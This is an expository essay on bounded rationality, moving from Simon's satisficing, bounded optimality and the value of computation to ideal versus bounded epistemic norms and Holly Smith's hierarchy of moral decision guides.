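The best threshold is 80. If she has found an apartment that scores 80, she has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one at the next viewing, and a better one would score 10 points higher on average. Another viewing therefore adds 2 points on average, the same number of points that the viewing takes away.

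Critics object that choosing a threshold may be as hard as finding the best apartment. To calculate the figure of 80, the searcher had to know how the scores were spread. But she doesn't need the exact figure, since any threshold from 70 to 87 comes within two points of the best result. She can also adjust her threshold as she learns what is available. Simon suggested that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce.

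A defender of optimising could argue that the table supports their view, because it justifies satisficing only as the way to get the most after costs. On a common reading, Simon made the stronger claim that satisficing is itself the standard for judging a choice, so a searcher who takes an adequate apartment has not fallen short, even if a better one was nearby.

### Rational outcomes and rational processes

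Simon also distinguished *substantive* rationality, which concerns what a person chooses or believes, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how she arrives at it. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, quotes his view that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Limits on thinking affect the process first. For example, many theories of belief require people to respond to new evidence at once. But how long a doctor may reasonably take to absorb a laboratory report depends on how she should think it through and how long that takes.

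Adelaida's bomb shows how much can depend on the reasoning process. She could not work out the square root of ((3323344 + 363831)/147487) in time, but someone in the habit of rounding might have. The numerator is about 3.7 million and the denominator about 150,000, so the fraction is roughly 25 and the code, its square root, is probably 5.

Rounding works here only because the code is a whole number. It would be useless on a lock that needed seven decimal places. Simon made this point by comparing rationality to a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the mind, because nobody could explain how scissors cut by studying one blade. *Ecological rationality* is the view that a method of thinking is rational only relative to an environment. Thorstad gives two reasons to accept it. Success on a single occasion is largely luck, and all the best-known mental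 shortcuts work well in some environments and badly in others.

### Checking beliefs for consistency

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that people cannot even meet the familiar requirement that their beliefs be consistent. One way to test some beliefs is to list every combination of truth values that the statements in them could have and look for one that makes all the beliefs true. With 140 independent statements, there are 2^140 combinations, or about 1.4 × 10^42. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check them. (Cherniak's own figure was 138 statements.)

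Checking every pair of beliefs is not enough to show that the whole set is consistent. "My keys are in the car or the kitchen", "They are not in the car" and "They are not in the kitchen" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The encyclopedia describes the combinations to be checked as pairs, but 140 beliefs make only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, which a computer could check easily.

Cherniak's figures are for the slowest method. Modern programs often solve much larger problems of this kind quickly by ruling out many combinations at once. But no known method is fast in every case, and people have far more than 140 beliefs, so his conclusion still holds for human beings.

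Cherniak proposed that a *minimally rational* person need only eliminate some of her inconsistencies some of the time, because she often has better things to do. That may be too lenient, since someone who removed a few inconsistencies one day a week and ignored the rest would qualify. He therefore added a theory of *feasible inferences*, which expects more of people when the relevant information comes to mind easily. On this theory, contradicting oneself within one conversation is a worse failing than holding a belief that conflicts with something learned at school and long forgotten.

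### Choosing the best program

Cherniak described a minimum. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe the best that a limited machine can do. They observe that a program can be rational "in principle" and still be useless. A chess program that works out the right move may take 10^50 times too long to do it. Their alternative is *bounded optimality*: running the program that does best among all the programs a given machine can run in a given environment. In symbols:

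*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* in *L*ₘ

Here *M* is the machine, *L*ₘ is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. *V* is the expected value of what happens when the machine runs program *l* in those environments, and "argmax" gives the program with the highest *V*.

Some program always meets this standard, because a computer can hold only a finite number of different programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold 2^(2^26) of them, and at least one must have the best expected results at chess under tournament rules, where a player who thinks for too long loses.

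Russell and Subramanian give an example in which a machine has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for an answer worth 0.7. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best rule that finishes in time. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine must then give the best answer it has so far. If it runs only the third rule, it has a 30% chance of finishing, so the expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the first rule and then the second, it has a 50% chance of stopping with the first answer and a 30% chance of stopping with the second. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the machine should not start with the third rule, even though that rule gives the best answer.

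Bounded optimality satisfies "ought implies can" in one sense, because the machine can run the best program. But it may be impossible to find out which program that is, so bounded optimality is better suited to judging designs than to finding them. Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Similarly, Adelaida could press 5 but could not discover that she should.

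Russell and Subramanian also define a less strict standard, on which a program is good enough if it would match any rival when its own machine was faster by some constant factor. They show how to build a program that meets this standard even if it doesn't know when it will have to act. The program runs rules suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. In the three-rule example, it needs a machine four times as fast to do at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

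### When to stop thinking

Bounded optimality covers everything an agent will ever do, but an agent also has to decide when to stop thinking about a particular choice. The *value of computation* is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, before the cost of the thinking is subtracted. An agent should stop when no further course of thinking would gain more than it costs. (*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the same term for the gain *after* subtracting the cost, so there the rule is to stop when no computation has a positive value.)

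In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) analyse a simple case of this problem. Suppose a game-playing program has two moves available. It knows that the first wins half the time. The second move's win rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the program can learn about it by simulating games. Each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the program's score, where a win counts as 1.

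After *s* simulated wins and *f* losses, the program's estimate for the second move is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It starts at 1/2. A win would raise it to 2/3, and a loss would lower it to 1/3, in which case the program would choose the first move instead. The expected result after one simulation is therefore 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.583. That is 0.083 better than choosing immediately, so the simulation is well worth running.

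Suppose the simulated game is a win. One more game cannot improve the choice, because even a loss would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, equal to that of the first move. A program that looks only one step ahead will therefore stop here. But two losses in a row would bring the estimate down to 2/5 and make the first move better. If the program simulates one more game, and another only if that game is a loss, it gains 0.0167 on average for an average penalty of 0.0133, so it should continue. Similarly, a doctor may find that neither of two tests alone could change her prescription, although both together could.

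Hay and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead never makes a program compute for too long, but can make it stop too early. They also prove that the best policy in this example never uses more than 0.25/0.01 − 3 = 22 simulations. Some other problems have no such limit. Suppose the second move is known to win either one-third or two-thirds of the time. Whenever simulated wins and losses are level, the two possibilities are as likely as they were at the start, so the program should continue if the penalty for each simulation is small enough. Even under the best policy, the total penalty can therefore occasionally exceed the value of the decision, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

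Engineers still use this approach. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate software through its windows and buttons, weighing the benefits of gathering evidence and checking results, as well as of reasoning, against the time each takes.

### Resource rationality

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply similar ideas to people. A researcher who uses their method specifies the problem that a mental process solves, the operations the mind can perform, and how much of its resources each one uses. She then works out which process makes the best use of those resources and compares its predictions with what people do. Thorstad explains that an earlier approach, rational analysis, made only minimal assumptions about people's mental limits. Critics asked why it did not make accurate ones.

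One of Thorstad's examples is *matching*. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch, someone who has to name it should always say "pine". People instead tend to say "pine" about 70% of the time. They may be drawing one sample from what they know about such trees and giving that as their answer.

Always saying "pine" would be right 70% of the time. Answering from one sample is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and answering with the majority of three samples is right about 61% of the time. The two extra samples add only about three percentage points. If they take time the person could use for something else, a single sample may be the best policy.

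Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) suggest that three supposed biases may be rational ways to make decisions with limited resources. One of them is perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices.

Such explanations can be too easy to construct. A researcher who could decide how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour could make almost any mistake look efficient, so the theory needs independent evidence of these demands. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), replying to commentators, present the theory as an advance in method that helps explain how people think and how they could improve. Lieder's research page, *Resource rationality*, goes further and calls resource-rational strategies "a realistic normative standard". A successful explanation would not by itself establish that standard, because evolution or habit may have fitted people's minds to goals they have no reason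 to pursue.

### Simple rules that beat complex ones

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that shortcuts are sometimes *more* accurate, even for someone with unlimited time, whereas the case for them so far has been that they save effort but lose some accuracy. One of his examples is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule first checks the most reliable clue, perhaps whether each city has a top football team. If the clue favours one city, she picks that city and ignores the other clues. If not, she checks the next clue.

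Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999) on 20 real data sets, covering subjects such as school drop-out rates. They compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Each method learned from half the data and then made predictions about the other half.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
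|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the data it was fitted to and worse on new data. This is a sign of *overfitting*, in which a method learns accidental features of its examples along with the real pattern. A simple rule has less capacity to overfit.

The result doesn't show that ignoring information is generally best. The difference was three percentage points, and statisticians have ways to stop complex methods from overfitting. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found that giving weak clues little weight usually worked better than either ignoring them or counting them fully. But Gigerenzer's argument does refute the assumption that a person never judges worse by using more of her evidence.

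### What human error shows

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied the same kinds of shortcut and drew a gloomier conclusion. In a 1983 experiment, they described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Kahneman and Tversky took the laws of probability as the standard and concluded that people who judge probability by resemblance fall short of it.

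Others think such results may show that the standard is wrong. An essay on bounded optimality published by Edge points out that people are still the best examples of intelligent action in many areas, despite departing from the classical rules. It adds that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Thorstad shows how both sides can be partly right. One could call a mistaken belief rational if it came from a sensible way of thinking. Or one could call the belief irrational but the thinking rational, because the person could have avoided the mistake only by wasting effort. Thorstad adopts the second view for the purposes of his paper. On that view, Kahneman and Tversky can be right that people's answers are irrational and still overlook that the thinking behind them may have been rational.

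Limited computing power excuses some errors better than others. In the matching example, getting closer to the ideal takes extra samples. In Linda's case, the excuse is poor because the correct answer takes almost no calculation. A defender would have to argue that judging by resemblance usually works well, or that people misunderstand the question. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

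### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to think more also takes thought. If an agent must justify that thought by first thinking about its cost, and must justify each further step in the same way, it will never begin. Even one extra level can be a problem because, as Russell and Subramanian note, choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than making the original decision.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), proved several results of this kind. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities and must divide its computing time among them. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4 units.

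Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time in this way is *NP-complete*, even if the company knows exactly what each hour will save. A fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Choosing which options to investigate, and choosing which tests to run to find out what the world is like, are at least as hard.

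These results concern the hardest cases, and many real cases are easier. If each additional hour spent on a city saves no more than the hour before, the company can find the best division quickly. It could also settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer choose a program once. The program then handles many decisions without a separate justification for each step, so the effort of finding a good policy can be spread over all its later uses. Hay and colleagues' policy for stopping simulations is an example, because a program can calculate it in advance and then look up what to do. People have no designer, but they can acquire good habits through practice and instruction. But the solution is only as good as the designer's or teacher's expectations, and it gives little help to someone in a situation that no policy covers.

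The philosopher Adam Morton doubts that there is a formula for how limited agents should think. In *Human bounds* (2010), he argues that theories of optimal behaviour under limits can themselves "impose enormous computational or cognitive demands". Instead of rules, he would focus on good states that limited agents can hope to reach and the virtues that help them do so. In *Bounded Thinking*, he describes many of these virtues as ways of managing one's limitations. A doctor who senses that a case is beyond her and calls a colleague would show such a virtue. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of Morton's themes is that it can be hard even to know how hard a task will be.

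Conitzer and Sandholm's results support Morton's complaint about the demands of optimising. His positive view describes good human thinkers well, but it is less useful to someone who has to teach the virtue or build it into a machine, because that person still needs to know which signs of difficulty to respond to and how.

### Ideal norms and bounded norms

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr (2022) accepts that people cannot meet ideal norms of belief but defends those norms anyway. She starts with the word "ought". What someone ought to do, she argues, depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both use the library's rules. Similarly, people ought never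 to lose evidence, but if they do forget some, their beliefs ought to fit what they remember.

On this account, ideal and bounded norms are compatible because they share a ranking and hold different things fixed. But Carr argues that only ideal norms are fundamental, and that bounded norms depend partly on convention or on the context in which people apply them.

Carr gives the example of a mathematician who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr explains this reaction by supposing that people evaluate each other's reasoning so that they can trust each other's word. People with limited minds can agree only on a short list of approved steps, and many different lists would serve equally well.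 A thinker without such limits could use every valid step and would not need a list.

Carr also asks which limits should lower the standard. People usually make allowances for slow thinking and limited memory, but not for overconfidence or always thinking one's own side is right. Both kinds of limit are widespread, and people can reduce both to some extent. She concludes that people could have drawn the line between them elsewhere.

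Thorstad replies that a theory of bounded rationality need not rely on convention. It could require people to use whatever methods would make their own beliefs most accurate, given their limits. This is a good answer to the argument about approved steps, which depends on a particular view of what evaluating beliefs is for. Carr accepts that readers may reject that argument, but she thinks the problem of choosing which limits count would be enough to make her case.

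Thorstad addresses that problem with a distinction from cognitive science. A mind's *architecture* is what stays constant over time and across tasks, such as the capacity of its working memory, while its contents and strategies can change. He proposes to take the architecture as given and judge everything else. Slow processing then lowers the standard an agent must meet, but overconfidence does not, because the same mind could have reasoned to a better opinion.

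This would help Kim, Monge and Strudler, who needed a principled way to excuse Adelaida but not the biased auditors. On Thorstad's proposal, Adelaida has an excuse if her mind is too slow, and the auditors have none if they could have used a fairer method. The line is still not sharp. Practice can make people faster at arithmetic, and von Kriegstein thinks biases like the auditors' come from general limits of human reasoning. The distinction is much clearer for a computer, where Russell and Subramanian's formula holds the machine fixed and compares the programs it could run.

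Thorstad describes two ways to understand the dispute. On the weaker reading, ideal and bounded norms answer different questions, and a full account of rationality needs both. On the stronger reading, there is only one kind of rationality, which takes agents' limits into account, and ideal theories are wrong about it. He prefers the stronger reading but does not argue for it. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, sketches how the stronger reading might develop into a direct challenge to ideal theories. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, a 2026 reply to Carr, argues that ideal theory cannot supply robust norms on its own, because philosophers must check that its results also hold in less ideal conditions.

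The weaker reading is more convincing, at least for an agent who is deciding how to think. If her limits really are fixed, Carr can agree that she ought to do the best she can within them, just as Kerry ought to return her books tomorrow. Carr and Thorstad still disagree about whether she is irrational for failing to do what she never could have done, and about which kind of norm explains the other. In practice, they disagree about which limits to treat as fixed, and Thorstad's proposal is a better starting point for deciding that than leaving it to convention.

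## What makes an act right and how to decide what to do

On one reading of the dispute between Carr and Thorstad, ideal and bounded norms answer different questions. Many moral philosophers reconcile ideal standards with limited agents in the same way. They treat the ideal standard as a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes acts right, and seek a separate decision procedure for choosing what to do. On this proposal, a doctor who cannot work out which drug would have the best consequences needs another way to choose, but her difficulty does not show that utilitarianism is flawed.

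### Separating the standard from the method

Critics of act-utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being, argued that it must be false because people cannot use it to make decisions. In 1971, Eugene Bales replied that it could still be a correct account of what makes acts right. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, trace the use of rules of thumb to approximate a utilitarian standard back to John Stuart Mill in 1861. *How We Decide in Moral Situations* therefore exaggerates the novelty of Bales's proposal when it says that everyone had previously expected the principle of utility both to explain what makes acts right and to guide decisions.

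In 1984, Peter Railton gave a different reason for the separation. People who constantly calculate the effects of their acts may lose the friendships and pursuits that make life worthwhile. In his example, Juan pays for an extra visit to his wife, Linda, who is feeling low, although giving the money to charity would do more good. Railton's consequentialist can admit that the visit falls short of the criterion and still think Juan should not become the sort of person who would cancel it, because such a person might do less good over a lifetime. But Juan must be willing to change his way of life if it turns out to do more harm than good.

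R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking in 1981. At the *critical* level, a person works out which principles or acts are best, and at the *intuitive* level, she applies principles she already has. Hare's archangel, who has unlimited powers of thought, can do all his moral thinking at the critical level. The "prole", at the other extreme, cannot think critically and has to rely on principles he has learned from others. Real people are somewhere in between, and Hare thought that how they should combine the two levels was partly a question for psychology. Agrawal and Danks point out that he lacked the data and mathematical tools to answer it. One such tool is the value of computation, which measures whether critical thinking is worth the time and effort it takes.

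Separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure answers the complaint that a moral theory must be false if nobody can do the calculations, but it leaves two problems. First, an agent who follows the procedure may be led to an act that is wrong by the criterion, and still needs to know which of the two to follow. Second, if a good procedure is one that leads people to act as the criterion requires, someone has to predict the procedure's results, which can be as hard as predicting the results of an act. Holly Smith's *Making Morality Work* is the most detailed attempt to solve both problems.

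### What it takes to use a principle

Smith begins by defining what it means for someone to be able to use a moral principle. In the *core* sense, four conditions must hold:

- The principle prescribes acts because they have some feature.
- The person believes that she could perform a certain act.
- She believes that this act would have the feature.
- If she wanted to derive an instruction from the principle, these beliefs would lead her to one.

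In the *extended* sense, her beliefs about the act must also be true, so if she follows the instruction, she will do what the principle requires.

*Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* illustrates the difference with three employees whose job is to open a safe and who want to carry out their job responsibilities. Sally knows that this is her job and knows the combination, so she can use the principle in both senses. Polly is just as confident but has the wrong combination, so she can use it only in the core sense. Molly has no idea what her job involves. She can tell herself to carry out her responsibilities, but she does not know of any act that would do so, so she cannot use the principle at all. This solves Bales's puzzle about the person who can derive only the useless instruction to maximise utility.

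The test applies to the person as she is when she has to decide. Smith explains in *Subjective Rightness* that it does not matter whether the person could use the principle if she had more information, more time or a quicker mind. The definition therefore covers slow thinking as well as missing facts. Adelaida, for example, cannot use the principle "enter the code that stops the bomb", because there is no number she believes to be the code.

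### Four reasons to demand usability

According to Smith, philosophers have given four main reasons why a moral theory should be usable. Some think it is part of the concept of morality that it can guide choices. Some argue that justice requires a morally successful life to be open to everyone, including the badly informed. Others hold that morality exists to improve social welfare, which it cannot do if people cannot follow it. Finally, a theory may be meant to bring about the pattern of acts it counts as best, and an unusable theory would fail to do so.

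The last two reasons concern what people actually do, so they support requiring extended usability. Core usability may be enough for the first two, as long as people who make honest mistakes have an excuse.

Error, ignorance and uncertainty can each prevent a person from using a moral theory. Smith describes security guards who have to evacuate a skyscraper hit by a plane, and whose moral code requires them to save the people inside. Tom is sure that the lifts will fail, so he sends everyone down the stairs. They die when the building collapses, although the lifts would have got them out. Tom's problem is error. Pete thinks there is an 80% chance that the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that people on the stairs will not get out in time. His problem is uncertainty, because he does not believe that either route will save them. Molly's problem is ignorance, because she has no relevant beliefs.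 Smith largely treats ignorance together with uncertainty.

### Three responses

A philosopher can respond to these obstacles in three ways. The *austere* response keeps the standard and attributes the failure to the agent's limitations. The *pragmatic* response changes the standard until people can use it. The *hybrid* response keeps the standard as the criterion of rightness and adds decision guides for people who cannot apply it directly.

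On the problem of error, Smith accepts the austere response. Requiring Tom only to do what he *believes* will save people, as a pragmatist might propose, would not fully protect him from error, because people can also be wrong about their own beliefs. In one of Smith's examples, Allison knows deep down that her daughter has a learning disability but cannot face it, and she would sincerely deny believing it. Smith concludes that no plausible theory can be usable in the extended sense by everyone. A less ambitious pragmatist could look for the theory that is usable most often, but Smith replies that this theory is very hard to identify, as Rosenqvist reports in *Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work*.

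The hybrid response to error has a similar difficulty. It would need rules that led people to the right acts despite their mistakes, and somebody would have to know which rules those were. On the austere response, Tom acted wrongly, but he was able to use his code to decide, and he is blameless because he did not know the facts. This satisfies the first two reasons for demanding usability but not the other two, which Smith argues no response to error can satisfy.

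Pete's code gives no guidance when neither route is sure to save anyone, so he is worse off than Tom in that he cannot express his moral values in his decision. Smith calls the ability to do this *autonomy*, and she adopts the hybrid response to uncertainty to preserve it. With a decision guide such as "choose the route more likely to save them", Pete would take the stairs, which offer a 50% chance against 20% for the lifts.

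The boundary between the two treatments is blurry because, as Smith admits, no clear line separates believing something from being extremely confident of it. This matters little in practice. If Tom were only 99% sure that the lifts would fail, a sensible guide would still send people to the stairs.

Rosenqvist suggests another response, which Smith does not discuss, that usability makes a moral theory better without making it more likely to be true. In physics, for example, Newton's law of gravitation is false but still useful and important. Rosenqvist's response fits how people often judge theories, but it does not help Pete decide.

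### Why one guide is not enough

Smith uses a case like Jill's to show why a theory needs several decision guides. Sue is treating Ron for a moderately serious illness, and her code requires her to do what is best for her patients. Without treatment, he will stay ill (a value of −500). Drug X will partly cure him (100). Drug Y has an 80% chance of curing him completely (1,000) and a 20% chance of killing him (−25,000).

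As in Jill's case, doing what is most likely to be best would be too dangerous, and maximising expected value favours the safer drug (the expected value of Y is −4,200). But Sue can use expected value as a guide only if she has estimated the probabilities and done the calculation, and many people facing harder decisions cannot do either in time.

Smith therefore proposes a ranked list of guides. The criterion itself comes first, for people who have no relevant doubts. Maximising expected value comes next, with value measured by the moral theory. Guides lower on the list need less information, and the last one permits any act the agent can perform. A person should use the highest guide she can apply, and the act it favours is *subjectively right* for her, whether or not it is objectively right.

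### Sue's decision from start to finish

The guides give different answers if Y has only a 1% chance of killing Ron. The expected value of Y is then 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−25,000) = 740, well above the 100 for X. What Sue should do depends on her beliefs when she has to decide.

| What Sue believes | Highest guide she can use | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Y will certainly cure Ron | Do what is best for the patient | Y |
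| Y has a 1% chance of killing him, and its expected value is 740 | Maximise expected value | Y |
| Y might kill him, but she has no idea how likely that is | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | X |
| She cannot compare the outcomes, but her predecessor gave Y to similar patients | Do what your predecessor did | Y |
| Nothing that bears on the choice | Do anything you can | Any option |

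Smith mentions all these guides but does not offer a complete ranking, and the place of "do what your predecessor did" in the table is a guess.

Now suppose Sue has no idea how likely Y is to kill Ron but knows what her predecessor did. She can apply both the worst-outcome guide, which favours X, and the predecessor guide, which favours Y, but she is not sure which ranks higher. Smith therefore adds *precepts*, rules for ranking the guides. The highest precept is the correct standard for ranking them, but Sue does not know what it is. She might be able to use a lower one, such as "follow the guide that you think most likely to rank higher". If she is 70% confident that the worst-outcome guide ranks higher, she gives X.

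Sue may also doubt that precept. Perhaps she should consider how badly each guide could go wrong, as well as how likely it is to rank higher. Smith therefore adds rules for ranking the precepts, rules for ranking those rules, and so on without end. Sue gets her answer at the first level where she has no doubts.

This arrangement stops the regress of standards that began with Harry's choice, because he can use minimax as a guide without having to believe that it correctly describes his duty.

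Smith holds that someone who has all the figures but has not yet done the sum cannot yet use the expected-value guide. In the 1% version, it would therefore be subjectively right for Sue to give X until she has multiplied, and then to give Y. Critics of Zimmerman's revised view objected to this kind of change, but it is less troubling here because the objectively right treatment stays the same while Sue thinks. However, Sue cannot work out from the ranking how long to spend on the sum before settling for an easier guide. She would need something like the value of computation to decide that.

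### Doubts that do not run out

Graham suspects that people become less certain as they move up the hierarchy. Someone who is unsure about two drugs may be even less sure how to rank decision guides, and may have no idea how to rank precepts. If she is uncertain at every level, the theory gives her no guidance. Graham also wonders whether any real person could understand so many guides.

Smith admits that her theory cannot help everyone. *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* (Clarke-Doane, 2021) quotes her as saying that she has found no way to rule out people with endless doubts, but expects them to be a "tiny minority" of deeper thinkers. Clarke-Doane finds it unsettling that people could lose their autonomy by thinking too hard. Smith also responds to the complaint that her theory is itself too demanding, saying that its difficulties are different from those of the theories she rejects,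 and less serious.

People who are not deep thinkers may also be left without guidance. In a later definition of Smith's, a person uses a principle indirectly only if she believes that her act is the one favoured by the highest-ranked decision guide she can use. Most people have never thought about how decision guides rank, so they may have no such belief. Smith could reply that they have it unconsciously. In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, she is inclined to count the unconscious beliefs of an employee who has opened the same safe so often that she no longer recalls the combination. A doctor who always looks up the risks when she can, and plays safe when she cannot, might have a ranking that she has never put into words.

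*Metanormative regress* (2024) defends another way to end the regress, which is to accept that at least one norm applies to all agents whatever they believe about it. This is in effect an austere response at some level of the hierarchy. It does not guarantee that a person with endless doubts can find out what the norm requires of her.

### Whether using a principle takes full belief

Graham's other objection is that Smith's definition of usability is too strict. Suppose someone knows only that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50% chance of having no effect. Surely she can use objective utilitarianism to decide to press it. Yet the definition seems to imply that she cannot, because it requires her to believe outright that an act has the feature the theory favours. If uncertain people can use objective principles, they do not need decision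 guides, and the austere response is enough for uncertainty as well as error, which is the conclusion Graham favours.

Smith anticipated this objection in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*. She argues that someone who thinks an act will *probably* fulfil her job responsibilities cannot use the principle "fulfil your job responsibilities", only a different principle that tells her to do what will probably fulfil them. Smith thinks people who say that Pete can obviously use his code have switched, without noticing, from the objective principle to a guide for uncertain people. She leaves open whether very high confidence might be enough, especially when little is at stake.

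Graham's example is weaker than it looks. Pressing the button will either do more good than not pressing it or make no difference, so the person can be certain that no alternative would produce more utility. She therefore has the full belief that Smith requires. If there were a small chance that the button would do harm, she would have to weigh that chance against the possible benefit, and objective utilitarianism gives her no method for doing so. Sue is in this situation, and a decision guide is useful in such cases.

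### Whether the guides belong to morality

Graham could accept this and still deny that the guides are part of a moral theory. On his view, the "ought" in "Jill ought to give drug B" is *pragmatic*, which means it concerns how to pursue one's goals under uncertainty. The devil uses the same "ought" when he decides to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because the plague will produce more suffering.

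Smith replies that Jill ought to give B even if she has no moral goals. Graham later revised his view to say that Jill rationally ought to give B if she had the goals of a morally conscientious person. Smith answers that people can also have ideals of financial or athletic success, so selecting the conscientious person's goals already involves a moral judgment. She compares this with an artist who wants to use the most beautiful colour but consults a rule about which colours are financially best. Even if he finds the right colour by following the rule, it is the wrong kind of advice for him.

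Smith is right that "Jill ought to give B" is more than a remark about what Jill wants. But Graham and Smith give Jill the same advice, and a person deciding between drugs does not need to know whether that advice belongs to morality or decision theory. The classification matters more for blame, which Smith thinks depends partly on the agent's beliefs about what is subjectively wrong.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding to do it

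Clarke-Doane argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even by people who know all the moral facts. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community might have a similar word, "ought*", that refers to a different property, and it may be true that we ought* not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts can still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought*. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought doesn't help, because it is equally true that she ought* to do what she ought*. Clarke-Doane concludes that what to do is not a question of fact, and that people settle it by forming an intention.

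He adds that people can also decide what to do without knowing what they ought to do. Moral sceptics doubt every moral claim, yet they deliberate and act much like everyone else. He argues that Smith is therefore wrong to think that people with endless doubts must lack autonomy.

Smith can answer the first argument with her definition of usability, which requires only that a person *could* derive an instruction from a principle if she wanted to. For example, a diner who cares nothing for dietary law can still use that law to work out that she should not eat the pork chop. A theory can pass this test without settling whether to follow it, so Clarke-Doane's argument is against a stronger demand. In the book, Smith also sets aside whether deliberation ends in a belief, because she thinks her argument doesn't depend on the answer.

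The point about autonomy is harder to answer. Smith can say that a sceptic who simply picks an option has not expressed any moral values. But Rosenqvist observes that few people, even utilitarians, have values that match any moral theory. If utilitarianism were unusable, utilitarians could still decide by the values they actually have. Autonomy is therefore a good reason to provide guides for people who accept a theory and want to follow it, but a weaker reason to think that every theory must guide everyone.

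### Whether an unusable criterion has any bearing on life

Some philosophers have a more basic worry about separating the criterion from the procedure, which is that a criterion nobody can apply may seem to explain nothing about how to live. James Hudson complained in 1989 that objective utilitarianism gives people instructions in a form they cannot use. *How We Decide in Moral Situations* remarks that after Bales, utilitarians "basically bowed out of the deliberation business".

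A criterion can shape decisions without anyone applying it directly. It supplies the values that many guides use. If Sue's code required her to respect her patients' wishes rather than promote their health, a different outcome would be worst, and the same guide could favour a different drug. The criterion also determines what she needs to find out, such as how often Y kills. And people can use it to test procedures. For example, a hospital can compare how patients fare under two prescribing rules, using time and records that no doctor has at the bedside.

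Smith adds that whether an agent is indirectly applying a moral criterion depends on why she follows the guide. Liz, for example, applies act-utilitarianism indirectly because she believes it is true and maximises expected utility as the best guide to it that she can use. Ned also maximises expected utility, but if he thinks that doing so is his whole duty, he is applying a different theory, even if he and Liz always act alike.

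This answer is most convincing when people can observe at least some of what the criterion counts as valuable. A hospital can count deaths, but not all the effects of its prescribing rules over the next thousand years. If the distant effects are large and differ between the rules, comparing deaths may lead the hospital to choose the wrong one. A utilitarian who relies on such a comparison has to assume that the distant effects roughly cancel out or tend to favour the same rule as the effects she can measure.

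## Moral rules as a way to save thought

Moral rules such as "keep your promises" and "do not lie" can save thought, just as a hospital's prescribing rule spares its doctors the work of finding the best drug for every patient. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, can treat moral rules as useful habits. Rule consequentialists go further and make rules part of the criterion of rightness.

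### Rule consequentialism and two objections

According to rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally adopted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from 1712 by George Berkeley, who held that people should base the rules on the good of mankind and their actions on the rules.

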